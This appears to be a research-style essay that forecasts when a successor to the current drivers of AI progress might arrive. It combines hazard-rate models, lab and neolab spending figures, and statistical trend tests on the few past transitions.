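These estimates can be tentatively converted into a difficulty step for drivers. Suppose a driver improves software quality tenfold. At the central ratio, effort would then have to rise 5.3-fold to restore the hazard rate, which would take 4.9 years if effort grows by 40% a year. The 90% interval gives 3.3 to 9.4 years.

The central estimate of 4.9 years depends on two guesses, the tenfold figure and the 40% growth rate, so its closeness to the short list's average gap of 5.6 years shouldn't reassure anyone. At 11% growth, the estimate becomes sixteen years.

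In the Jones model, the difficulty of further progress depends on how good the software already is, whether it got there through a thousand small improvements or one large one. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the threefold yearly gain in software efficiency to small changes. If the model applied to drivers, two years of ordinary tuning would make the next driver almost as hard to find as a tenfold breakthrough would. It is hard to see why. A better schedule for adjusting the learning rate during training leaves less tuning to do, but the alternatives to the transformer remain to be explored. Small improvements may even raise the odds of a driver by reducing the compute that experiments need.

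Efficiency is also an odd way to measure a driver such as test-time reasoning, which gets better answers by spending more computing on each question. Ho and Arden Berg tried to put it on the same scale. According to the summary in Epoch AI's list, they found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. By that measure, the 2024 driver was no smaller than the 2017 one, even though the field had tried many ideas in between. That is evidence against a model in which each new best idea improves on the last by less. But the comparison has only two points, and effort had at least doubled between them, so it doesn't show that the second driver was as easy to find as the first.

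Tom Cunningham's apple-picking model distinguishes more directly between small and large discoveries. In it, research opportunities are like apples at different heights. AI agents pick the low ones quickly and cheaply, then stall, and further spending on agents brings little until a more capable generation can reach higher ones. Meanwhile, people keep working on the higher apples. In March 2026, Cunningham estimated, on what he called a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional effort before stalling.

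The examples behind the model are mostly small improvements. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11%. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model of roughly GPT-2's ability as fast as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. The largest ideas came from people. One was Muon, a new method for updating a network's weights, which cut the time by 21%. Labs have since used it in far larger models. Two of the patches that AI systems helped write saved about 1% each.

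The speedrun also shows progress slowing. The time fell more than sixfold in half a year, from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 7 that November. The next fivefold gain, to 1.4 minutes, took until early 2026. It looks like a set of ideas is running out, but nobody recorded how much effort went in, so we can't work out δ.

Cunningham's model assumes, for simplicity, that discoveries don't make new ones possible. For drivers, that effect may be the most important one. Scaled transformers created many small problems worth solving, and also made test-time reasoning possible. If a driver opens up more routes to its successor than it closes off, δ is negative and the hazard rises at each arrival. If η and g are also positive, drivers would arrive faster and faster. The shrinking gaps between drivers on the short list are consistent with that, but an author's better memory for recent events could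 also produce them.

Large improvements may also require experiments near full scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson of XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing to find and validate. If that holds for drivers, effort in Kortum's model should be measured by the number of attempts near full scale. OpenAI's nine-to-one split between experiments and final training runs in 2024 would pay for about nine full-size experiments, and that number would stay the same as the budget grew if the proportion didn't change. Cumulative effort would then grow linearly instead of exponentially, and the hazard rate for drivers would fall roughly as 1/t even if spending tripled every year.

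The transformer was invented with modest computing power. Google's researchers trained their best version of it in 2017 on eight chips in three and a half days. GPT-3, which demonstrated what the transformer could do, needed an enormous amount of computing. So inventing a driver may depend on how many ideas people try, and demonstrating it on how many they have the computing power to test at scale.

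Spending data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 don't show which of these limits matters more. An analysis that measured research computing in raw terms found that researchers and computing could easily replace each other. When the same analysis measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, it found that neither could replace the other at all.

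## How much of the research is looking for a successor?

Most AI research improves the driver that already exists. Engineers clean training data, tune reinforcement learning and make models run faster, and little of that work is likely to turn up a replacement. If only part of the effort can produce a successor, the hazard rate should depend on that part:

h(t) = c · (s(t) · R(t))^η

Here s is the share of research effort aimed at alternatives to the present driver.

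Suppose a field spends 100 units of effort a year and aims 30% of it at alternatives. Some years later it spends 300 units a year and aims 10% at alternatives. Total effort has tripled, but the effort spent looking for a successor is still 30 units. With η at 0.5, a forecaster who looked only at total effort would expect the hazard to have risen by 73%, when it hasn't changed.

If AI research grows by 11% a year, as Davidson estimated, a fall in the share s from 30% to 10% over ten and a half years would cancel the growth. At the leading labs, where effort roughly triples every year, s would have to fall by about two-thirds every year, from 30% to 0.12% in five years. A shrinking share could therefore easily explain a flat hazard if research grows at Davidson's rate, but it would have to become implausibly small if research grows as fast as it does at the leading labs.

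The formula is too strict in one respect, because work on the present driver sometimes produces the next one. For example, researchers found chain-of-thought prompting while studying how to get more out of language models. If a unit of ordinary research is a tenth as likely to lead to a successor as a unit aimed at alternatives, the effective search in the example grows from 37 units to 57, or by 54%. The share s matters most if successors come from outside the mainstream, as deep learning did.

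### What the laboratories disclose

No leading lab publishes s, and the available spending figures only put loose limits on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. Only part of the rest can be counted as a search for alternatives, because it includes synthetic data and trial runs for the next large model as well as basic research. The companies don't report these separately.

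The closest available breakdown comes from press reports of OpenAI's 2024 finances, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would put 2024 research spending at about $2 billion, or 40% of a $5 billion total. A longer period would raise that share, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it decides which experiments count as research.

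Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a similar figure in an interview that Versolexis transcribed. He said about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation. But innovation covers much more than alternatives to the current paradigm. It would include adding continual learning to today's models, which Genewein and colleagues count as an evolution of that paradigm. Hassabis's remark therefore leaves open how much of DeepMind's effort is looking for a successor. The share might be close to half if such an addition could be the next driver, as reasoning was in 2024, or a few percent if only a new architecture or training procedure counts.

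Total research spending has grown quickly. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Unless the share aimed at alternatives fell by about four-fifths or more in that year, Anthropic's spending on the search for a successor grew.

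Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing between training, research and customers. It does say that customers want more computing than it has. That gives it a reason to let research's share fall, because a chip that tests an unproven architecture could be earning money instead.

New entrants can also raise total effort without adding much to the search for a successor. A company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip many of the experiments that found it. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

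### Money for other approaches

Investors have been funding some alternatives directly through neolabs, which are research companies, typically founded by well-known AI scientists, that raise large sums before they have much to sell. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. These figures overstate the search for a successor, because many neolabs work on the present driver.

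The largest sum went to Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026. The companies didn't disclose the price (The Insider, *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*), but a source told Reuters it was $5 billion (TechNews, *傳輝達砸 50 億美元，投資 OpenAI 共同創辦人新創公司*, 2026), which fits the $8 billion total that Singh gives. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

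Very little is public about how SSI will spend the money. Sutskever has said the work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the brain functions. Omni's *Nvidia satsar 50 miljarder på AI-startup med ny teknik* also quotes him on a new mountain to climb, beyond language models like ChatGPT.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more open about his alternative. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world works instead of predicting text. It also describes Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January and later $1 billion to train models with much less data and computing.

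Two other rounds of similar size went mainly to automating research. Mirendil raised $1 billion after raising $200 million in June, according to Rojas (2026) in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. Ámbito describes the company's aim as autonomous AI systems. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, whose AI agents have run more than 5,000 cycles of improving its own models and infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion*.

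| Company | Aim | Reported funding | Looking for a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Mostly undisclosed, "beyond language models" | $8 billion | Probably |
| AMI Labs | Models of the physical world | About $1 billion | Yes |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from less data and computing | $1.18 billion | Probably |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Customisable AI | $2 billion | Mostly not |
| Mirendil | Autonomous AI systems | $1.2 billion | Only indirectly |
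| Discovery Loop | Automated improvement of AI | $1.2 billion | Only indirectly |

The first three companies have raised about $10.2 billion, nearly four-fifths of it by SSI. That total is a minimum because it leaves out other companies, such as Ineffable Intelligence. David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, founded Ineffable to build AI that learns from experience instead of human text.

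If the three neolabs spent their $10.2 billion evenly over three years, they would spend $3.4 billion a year. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spends about $12 billion a year on training, research and internal use. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI, though that includes serving customers. If half of OpenAI's money went into research, the neolabs would account for about 8% of the combined total. So s, measured in money, depends mainly on what the large labs do.

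Money may be the wrong measure of work on early ideas, which can be cheap to test. The transformer needed only eight chips, and a few dozen researchers working on something unusual might raise the hazard more than thousands of chips running variations on a known method. But other researchers may not be able to build on what the neolabs learn, since Singh reports that only slightly more than half of the 29 have published any code.

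### Is the field narrowing?

If the labs concentrate on one approach, universities might keep others alive. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that the diversity of topics in AI preprints had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and more influential, and company researchers favoured deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing.

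These results predate ChatGPT, and they show less about s than the title suggests. Diversity measures how evenly research is spread across topics, so if it stays level while the number of papers doubles, unfashionable topics also get about twice as many papers. The transformer also came from deep learning research at one of those companies, so research that looked narrow in 2017 still contained the next driver. A more recent finding, that natural scientists who use AI study a slightly narrower range of topics, is about other sciences and is little evidence about new kinds of AI.

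In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans instead studied whether large fields are slower to displace their established work. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. In large fields, the most-cited papers also tended to keep their position from year to year, and new papers were less likely to disrupt existing work.

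Chu and Evans suggest that when many papers appear at once, readers fall back on the well-known ones and few new ideas get enough attention to spread. If the same thing happens in AI, η is below 1 even for research aimed at alternatives. If a field grows tenfold and each project's chance of displacing the established approach halves, displacements come five times as often, which corresponds to an η of 0.7. For growth to have no effect on the rate of displacement, each project's chance would have to fall by nine-tenths.

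The problem should be less serious in AI once someone has demonstrated a new method at scale. A citation depends on somebody reading the paper, but a model that scores far higher on a benchmark is hard to overlook. Reasoning models, for example, became dominant within months of o1-preview. Before such a demonstration, the crowding may be just as bad, because someone has to pick the idea out of thousands and give it enough compute to show what it can do.

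### When the present driver stops paying

So far s has been a number that drifts up or down, but labs could also change it deliberately. According to Astral Codex Ten, frontier labs won't risk new paradigms while language models still turn scale into results, and will look for one in earnest only when they stop. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect paradigm shifts mainly as a response to reaching the current paradigm's ceiling. Both descriptions amount to a hazard with two states:

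- h(t) = h₀ while the present driver pays
- h(t) = h₁ after it stalls, with h₁ much larger than h₀

Alexander expects the confusion after a stall to last a few months. This fits a rate h₁ of 2 a year, which gives a median wait of about four months. The table uses this rate, an h₀ of 0.1 a year and four more good years for the present driver, and compares the result with the constant rate of 0.18 from the short list.

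| | Constant hazard | Two-state hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Successor arrives before the stall | 51% | 33% |
| If it hasn't, it arrives within a year of the stall | 16% | 86% |
| Average time spent stalled | 2.7 years | 4 months |

Under the two-state hazard, the present driver is more likely to run out before a successor arrives, but running out matters much less. This is the argument for extrapolating the trend straight through a change of driver. Nobody can check h₁ in advance, though, because a period in which the driver still works provides information only about h₀. Under this model, the nine years since the transformer would be almost no evidence of how long labs would take to replace it if they had to.

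The two models also differ on the effect of spending. More spending brings the successor sooner if the hazard simply rises with effort, but with a two-state hazard, spending that prolongs the present driver postpones the search. In the example, if extra money keeps the driver going for six years instead of four, the chance of a successor within five years drops from 91% to 39%, because the stall now falls outside that window. Progress continues in the meantime, so the delay may not matter to a forecaster who cares only about capability.

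In the comments on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that companies have little reason to build a frontier model that keeps learning after release while they replace their models every few months, but would have much more reason to if scaling began to fail. Another agreed that research won't fully shift until then, but thought the companies, including SSI, were already working hard on every available approach.

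The money that SSI and AMI Labs have raised supports the second reader's view. Investors are funding alternatives while language models are still improving. They have good reason to, since a method that cut training costs would be worth more to an industry spending tens of billions than to a small one. A profitable driver may therefore lower s at the large labs and raise it elsewhere.

Test-time reasoning is hard to fit into the two-state model. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, models without reasoning were improving quickly, so there was no stall at that point. But their record had barely moved between March 2023 and February 2024, when work on reasoning was probably under way. That pause could be the stall that prompted the work, which would fit need-driven arrivals, or it could be an ordinary gap between large models.

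### Where would the proposals come from?

Alexander's forecast requires the labs to have proposals "already lying around" when scaling fails. This is in tension with his claim that they won't risk pursuing alternatives before then, because someone has to develop the proposals while scaling still works. If s is very small, there may be few to choose from.

The contrary view is that foundational ideas need years of earlier work that labs cannot rush in a crisis. In a passing remark about how quickly labs can catch up, Epoch AI mentions the time needed to find out what works, citing reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It took more than two and a half years to get from chain-of-thought prompting to o1-preview, even though labs had plenty of money and language models were already good enough to use the technique. An idea that still needed its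 first convincing experiment would presumably take longer.

The time needed also depends on the kind of idea. Genewein and colleagues' list of possible paradigm shifts includes neuromorphic chips, which imitate the spiking of neurons, and analogue computing. A stalled lab couldn't try either at scale until someone had manufactured the hardware. The list also includes using reinforcement learning from the start of training and giving models an explicit representation of the world. Those might run on existing chips, and they resemble what Silver and LeCun are working on.

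A forecaster who can't tell whether a usable proposal exists can average over both possibilities. Suppose they are equally likely, and the hazard after a stall is 2 a year if a usable proposal exists but stays at 0.18 if none does. The chance of a successor within a year of the stall is then 51%, instead of the 86% that Alexander's optimism would imply. If the year passes without one, the probability that no usable proposal exists rises from 50% to 86%, and the estimated hazard falls from 1.09 a year to 0.43. On this view, a few months without progress would be normal, but a full year would suggest that there was nothing usable.

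Research on alternatives can therefore matter even if it produces no new driver before the present one stalls. In this example, if the neolabs and universities raised the chance that a usable proposal exists from 50% to 70%, the chance of a successor within a year of the stall would rise from 51% to 65%.

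## Can a handful of past transitions show which effect is stronger?

More research effort may raise the hazard rate, and each past discovery may lower it by leaving fewer to find. If the gaps between past drivers have been shrinking, the first effect has probably been stronger, and if they have been growing, the second probably has. But the short list has only three arrivals since 2010, and the long list only five since 1956, so there are few gaps to compare.

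### How well do three arrivals fix a rate?

If we assume for now that the rate has been constant since 2010, three arrivals in 16.9 years give a best estimate of 0.18 a year, but many other rates could have produced three arrivals by chance. The usual way to find the plausible range is to exclude rates that would make this record surprising. At 0.037 a year, the average number of arrivals over the period is 0.62, and the chance of three or more is 2.5%. At 0.52 a year, the average is 8.8, and the chance of three or fewer is also 2.5%. The rates in between make up the exact 95% confidence interval. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

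The chance of a new driver within five years is 17% at the bottom of that interval and 93% at the top. The scale-free prior gives 54% by averaging over these possibilities, and a forecaster with a different prior could defend a very different number.

The interval narrows slowly as arrivals accumulate. A forecaster would need about 35 arrivals for the top of the interval to be only twice the bottom. At 0.18 arrivals a year, that would take nearly 200 years.

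The long list gives a narrower interval, from 0.023 to 0.165 arrivals a year, or an 11% to 56% chance of an arrival within five years. The interval is narrower only if the rate stayed constant from 1956 until today, which a forecaster comparing effort with exhaustion doesn't want to assume.

### Has the rate been rising?

Reliability engineers face the same problem when they try to find out whether a machine breaks down more often as it ages. They usually use the power-law process, in which the rate of events is proportional to t^(k−1), where t is the time since counting began. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is 2, it grows in proportion to time, and if k is below 1, it falls. The formula resembles the Weibull hazard used earlier for gaps, except that t does not reset to zero at each arrival.

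With n arrivals at times t₁ to tₙ in a period of length T, the best estimate of k is

k = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

Each arrival adds ln(T/t) to the sum, where t is its date. Late arrivals add little, so a list crowded towards the end has a small sum and a large k. In the long list, the arrivals come 11, 54, 61, 66 and 68 years into a 70.9-year period. They add 1.86, 0.27, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.04, which total 2.40, so k is 5/2.40, or 2.1.

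The estimate of k suggests a rising rate, but its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 4.3, which includes a constant rate and a falling one. The estimate also tends to be too high when there are few events, by 25% on average with five arrivals. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 1.7.

Two standard tests check whether a constant rate could have produced such a list. Both rely on the fact that a constant rate would scatter the arrivals over the period as if someone had picked their dates at random (Lindqvist 2006, *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*). The Laplace test adds up the dates and checks whether the total is suspiciously large. The Military Handbook test adds up their logarithms instead. The Laplace test is the best possible test if the rate grows exponentially, and the Military Handbook test is the best if the rate follows a power law.

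For the long list, the Laplace test gives a p-value of 0.035, meaning that a constant rate would produce arrivals at least this late 3.5% of the time. The Military Handbook test gives 0.10, mainly because it gives more weight to early arrivals such as the multilayer perceptron of 1967, which supplies 1.86 of the 2.40 in its sum of logarithms. Such an early arrival would have been unlikely if the rate had been climbing from almost nothing.

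The p-values of 0.035 and 0.10 are on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold, but a forecaster has no good reason to prefer the smaller one, because both tests are respectable. *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process*, by Bain, Engelhardt and Wright, compares several tests for a rising rate, including these two. *Adaptive tests of homogeneity for a Poisson process* (2009) reports that earlier comparisons of six tests favoured the same pair.

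The result depends more on the list than on the test. The table repeats the calculation for several versions.

| List | Arrivals | k | 95% interval for k | p, Military Handbook | p, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | 5 | 2.1 | 0.7 to 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Long list without 1967 | 4 | 7.5 | 2.0 to 16 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Long list without 2022 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.5 to 3.8 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 1965, 1990, 2010, 2017, 2024 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.1 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
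| Short list | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 5.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Short list without 2022 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.2 to 5.2 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Short list plus an arrival today | 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 6.2 | 0.055 | 0.05 |

The entries for 1967 and 2022 are the doubtful ones. Dropping the 1967 entry makes the acceleration look overwhelming, while dropping the 2022 entry makes it disappear. The fourth row is a list that an equally well-informed person might draw up, counting expert systems and the turn to machine learning as drivers and leaving out both doubtful entries. It has as many arrivals as Alexander's list but provides hardly any evidence of a rising rate.

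Because the list is short, the results are also sensitive to when the next driver arrives. If a new driver arrived today, the p-values would fall from nearly 0.2 to about 0.05. If none arrived before late 2033, k would drop from 2.1 to 1.2.

Even a small p-value wouldn't prove a trend. Lindqvist warns that both tests check for a constant-rate Poisson process, so they can also reject a renewal process that has very uneven gaps and no trend. Peter Lewis and David Robinson proposed dividing the Laplace statistic by the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their average. On the long list that ratio is 1.2, and the correction raises the p-value from 0.035 to 0.07. On the short list, whose gaps are unusually even, the correction lowers it from 0.19 to about 0.05, but this result means little because three gaps are too few to estimate their spread.

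A rank test, which uses only the order of the gaps, avoids that estimate. The gaps on the short list are seven, five and two years, the order that most strongly suggests acceleration. But three gaps can come in only six orders, and a process with no trend would produce this one a sixth of the time, so a rank test on three gaps cannot give a p-value below 0.17. The long list has five completed gaps, with only one pair, the 11 and 43 years, out of order, which gives a p-value of 0.04.

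The tests are weak because there are so few events. If the rate had grown in proportion to time, the Military Handbook test would detect the growth at the 5% level in only 36% of histories with five arrivals and 23% of those with three. It would need fifteen arrivals to detect it 80% of the time. Statisticians usually evaluate such tests on far more data. *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (2018), for example, simulated sets of five and 25 processes with about twenty events in each process, or about a hundred events in the smaller set.

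Ten events can be enough if the trend is strong. *Weibull*, part of the reliability handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a prototype machine that failed ten times in a 1,500-hour test, with the first three failures in the first 43 hours. The formula above gives k = 0.54, and a constant failure rate would produce an apparent improvement this strong only about 1% of the time. In another example from the handbook, six of ten units failed, and a rising failure rate fits somewhat better than a constant one, but NIST cautions that it is hard to choose a model from the data alone with so few failures.

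This uncertainty also affects forecasts. On the short list, a power-law rate with k = 2.1 gives an 89% chance of a new driver within five years, compared with 59% for a constant rate. The chance is 30% at one end of the interval for k and almost 100% at the other.

### How many arrivals would an ideal observer need?

There is a limit to how much anyone could learn from a few gaps, whatever test they use, so better statistics can't fix this. Li and colleagues calculate the limit for a deliberately easy case. An observer sees the exact date of every arrival and must decide whether the rate is constant or each arrival multiplies it by the same factor, raising its logarithm by ℓ. The observer knows the starting rate and the size of ℓ, and decides once, after n gaps.

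The evidence comes from comparing each gap with what the two hypotheses predict. Both predict the same first gap. By the second, their log rates differ by ℓ, by the third they differ by 2ℓ, and so on. The information in a gap is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, so over n gaps it adds up to

ℓ² × (0² + 1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

For small ℓ and many gaps, the evidence follows a bell curve, and the chance of a mistake in either direction is 5% when this sum reaches 10.8. Solving for n gives

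n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

If each arrival raises the rate by 10%, the observer needs about 16 gaps, which would take about 48 years starting from a rate of 0.18 arrivals a year. By the same formula, the smallest rise the observer could detect with five gaps is ℓ = 0.51, or an increase of about two thirds per arrival.

Li and colleagues proved that the constant 3.19 is correct in the limit as ℓ approaches zero. For larger steps it is an approximation, and their exact calculations show that it is too optimistic.

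| Rise in the rate per arrival | ℓ | Gaps needed, formula | Gaps needed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.0039 | 129 | 130 |
| 4% | 0.037 | 29 | 30 |
| 31% | 0.27 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 145% | 0.90 | 3.4 | 5 |

For five gaps, the exact calculation gives a smallest detectable ℓ of about 0.65, instead of 0.51. The rate would have to almost double at every arrival for the effect to be detectable.

They also proved a lower bound that holds for a step of any size. With five gaps, no test can keep both kinds of error at 5% if the rate rises by less than 32% per arrival. With three gaps, the threshold is 82%. The bound applies whether or not the observer knows the starting rate.

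Nobody knows the starting rate for AI drivers. Li and colleagues suggest that estimating it from the same gaps would require about 1.59 times as many gaps, but they haven't proved this. If they are right, five gaps could reveal an effect only if the rate nearly tripled at each arrival, and an effect that large is well outside the range where the formula applies.

The problem is worse if the observer doesn't know ℓ and knows only that the rate rises, with no minimum size for the rise. Then no test based on a fixed number of gaps can guarantee anything, because the true rise could be too small to detect. The theorem also covers only a single decision at a planned time, and someone who rechecks after every arrival will raise false alarms more often.

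On the short list, the gaps shrink from seven years to two years over two steps, which suggests that the rate rose by a factor of about 1.9 at each step, or ℓ = 0.63. But random gaps vary so much that this estimate has a standard error of about 0.9, so these three gaps can't show whether ℓ is positive.

The theorem is about a rising rate, but for small steps the same arithmetic applies to a falling one. A difficulty step of 0.95 would show up in about five gaps if the observer knew the starting rate and research effort stayed flat. But effort has grown throughout, which creates a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve.

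### The same steady record, several explanations

In the model with both effects, growing effort raises the hazard and each arrival lowers it again. If the logarithm of effort rises by g per year and drivers arrive at a steady average of a per year, the two effects must balance, so ηg = δa. A steady record gives only this one equation, which can't determine both η and δ.

With effort growing 40% a year and a new driver arriving every 5.6 years, the condition becomes δ = 1.9η. It holds if η and δ are both zero, so that neither effort nor past discoveries matter, but also if η = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, or if η = 1 and δ = 1.9. These are very different views of how research works, but they all imply the same average past rate.

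Measuring difficulty by cumulative effort instead of by the number of arrivals doesn't separate the effect of effort from the effect of difficulty. When effort grows at a constant rate, current and cumulative effort rise in exact proportion. If the hazard is proportional to effort to the power η and inversely proportional to cumulative effort to the power φ, we can estimate only the difference η − φ from a period of such growth. Kortum's model, where both exponents are 1, then looks the same as a model where both are zero. Using calendar time doesn't help either, because the logarithms of current and cumulative effort both rise linearly with time.

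Constant gaps between transitions would fit the explanation in Astral Codex Ten, that recruiting more researchers offsets ideas getting harder to find, but they would fit equally well if neither effect existed.

The models do differ in how evenly they space arrivals. With a difficulty step, the hazard drops after each arrival and then climbs until the next, so the gaps are more even than under a constant rate, which produces some very short gaps and some very long ones. A forecaster can therefore compare the models by their likelihood, which is how probable each makes the exact dates. The table gives each model's likelihood relative to that of a constant rate, with the scale constant c chosen to fit each list as well as possible. Effort grows 40% a year for the short list and 11% for the long one, because 40% a year from 1956 would imply a 20-billion-fold increase.

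| Model | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 1 |
| Effort only (η = 0.5, δ = 0) | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Effort and difficulty (η = 0.5, δ set to balance) | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The balancing steps are 0.95 for the short list and 0.74 for the long one. The short list has fairly even gaps, so it favours the model with both effects, while the long list has arrivals crowded at the end, so it favours effort alone. Neither margin is large. The short list would move a forecaster from even odds between a constant rate and the model with both effects to about three to one for the latter. The crowding on the long list could also come from hindsight, which none of these models includes.

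### Was the rate always low?

As with Davidson's estimate for AGI, a forecast may fall during a long wait simply because the wait suggests that the rate was low all along. Suppose drivers arrive at a constant rate of either 0.3 or 0.05 a year, and the two are equally likely. The forecaster's initial estimate is the average, 0.175. After nine years without an arrival, the probability of the higher rate has dropped from 50% to under 10%, and the estimate has fallen to 0.074.

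A second forecaster might assume a single hazard that starts at 0.175 and declines along the same path because the search is using up its good ideas. The two forecasters agree on the probability of every possible length of the wait, so observing one gap can't show which of them is right.

Frank Proschan found a real case of this in 1963, in failures of the air-conditioning systems on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. When he pooled the intervals between failures, the failure rate seemed to fall with time since the last failure, which is odd for equipment that wears out. But the intervals on each plane were consistent with a constant rate. The rate differed between planes, and the longest intervals came mostly from the most reliable ones. If every plane had shared the same constant rate, the probability of the pooled pattern would have been only 0.007.

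Proschan could work this out because he had data from 17 planes. AI as a whole is a single process, and Lindqvist notes that for a single process nobody can really distinguish an unknown fixed rate from a rate that depends on past events.

An arrival would provide some information because the two explanations imply opposite changes in the forecast. If the first forecaster sees a driver arrive after nine years, the fast rate becomes more plausible and the estimate roughly doubles, from 0.074 to 0.147. If ideas are running out, the arrival uses up another one, and the rate should fall. The difference would show over many arrivals, but chance could easily hide it with only three.

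### Funding cuts and national differences

A forecaster can separate the effect of effort from that of difficulty only if the trend in effort changes. This happened twice in AI's history, during the AI winters, when funding fell in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s. If effort matters, fewer new drivers should have arrived in those years.

The winters were too short for this to be a good test. Together they lasted about twelve years, and at the long list's rate of 0.07 a year, the chance of no arrivals is 43% even if funding makes no difference. If the cuts had halved the hazard rate, the chance would be 65%. Alexander's list has no arrivals in either winter, which is therefore only weak evidence that effort matters, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the turn to machine learning counts as an arrival in 1990, during the second winter, the evidence slightly favours the view that funding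 makes no difference.

Research can also produce results long after it is funded. Deep learning took off around 2010 using neural-network training methods that researchers had developed by the 1980s. Attributing it only to effort in 2010 ignores the earlier work, but nobody knows how much credit to give each period.

Comparing countries seems more promising, since they spend different amounts in the same year. This could measure η separately from δ, because a discovery published in one country leaves the remaining ideas equally hard to find everywhere.

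But American companies produced all three drivers on the short list, so there is little variation. Suppose the United States had three times the research effort of the rest of the world. The chance that all three drivers would be American would be 42% if arrivals were proportional to effort, and 12.5% if effort made no difference and each side was equally likely to find the next driver. The record would therefore be about 3.4 times as likely under proportional arrivals, which is the strongest support three arrivals could give that hypothesis under these assumptions.

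A country's spending may also be high because of its past discoveries, since investors put money into places that have just produced a breakthrough. A country that makes a discovery first takes it from its rivals, so doubling one country's effort could greatly raise its share of drivers while hardly raising the number worldwide. Forecasting when the next driver will arrive requires the worldwide effect.

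### Separate records for separate fields

Vision, speech, games and language have each had their own sequence of leading methods, so a forecaster could compile four lists instead of one. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, shows that the Military Handbook test can combine such lists, even if their rates differ, by adding its sums of logarithms across processes. His example has three systems with six events between them, and the pooled test finds no trend (two-sided p = 0.58).

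Pooling records helps less than the total number of events suggests. Under Li and colleagues' theorem, information grows with the cube of the number of gaps in a record, so four independent records of five gaps each contain about as much information as a single record of eight gaps, not twenty. By the formula, pooling them would reduce the smallest detectable rise per arrival from two thirds to about 29%. In the aircraft data, Proschan found no significant trend in the individual planes, but a joint model for all 17, described in Lindqvist's 2006 review, estimated a slight rise in the failure rate (k = 1.16, p = 0.022).

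The four AI records aren't independent, though. Deep learning took over image and speech recognition at about the same time, and spread to games and language within a few years. A forecaster who counted its arrival in each record as a separate event would be far too confident.

Separate fields could still help to measure how arrivals respond to effort, given good figures for each field. Because the long-run rate of arrivals is ηg/δ, we could estimate the ratio η/δ by comparing fields that grew at different rates, assuming the ratio is the same in all of them. Estimating η and δ individually would require at least one field in which effort changed abruptly.

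### Counting smaller advances

Another way to get more events is to count smaller ones. In Li and colleagues' illustration, an observer needs 130 arrivals to detect acceleration if each idea improves AI by 1%, but only five if each improves it tenfold. The small ideas arrive so much faster that the observer can detect acceleration after about seven months on average, compared with 25 months for the large ones. These times depend on the assumption that AI is already improving itself at a given speed, but the example shows why fine-grained records help.

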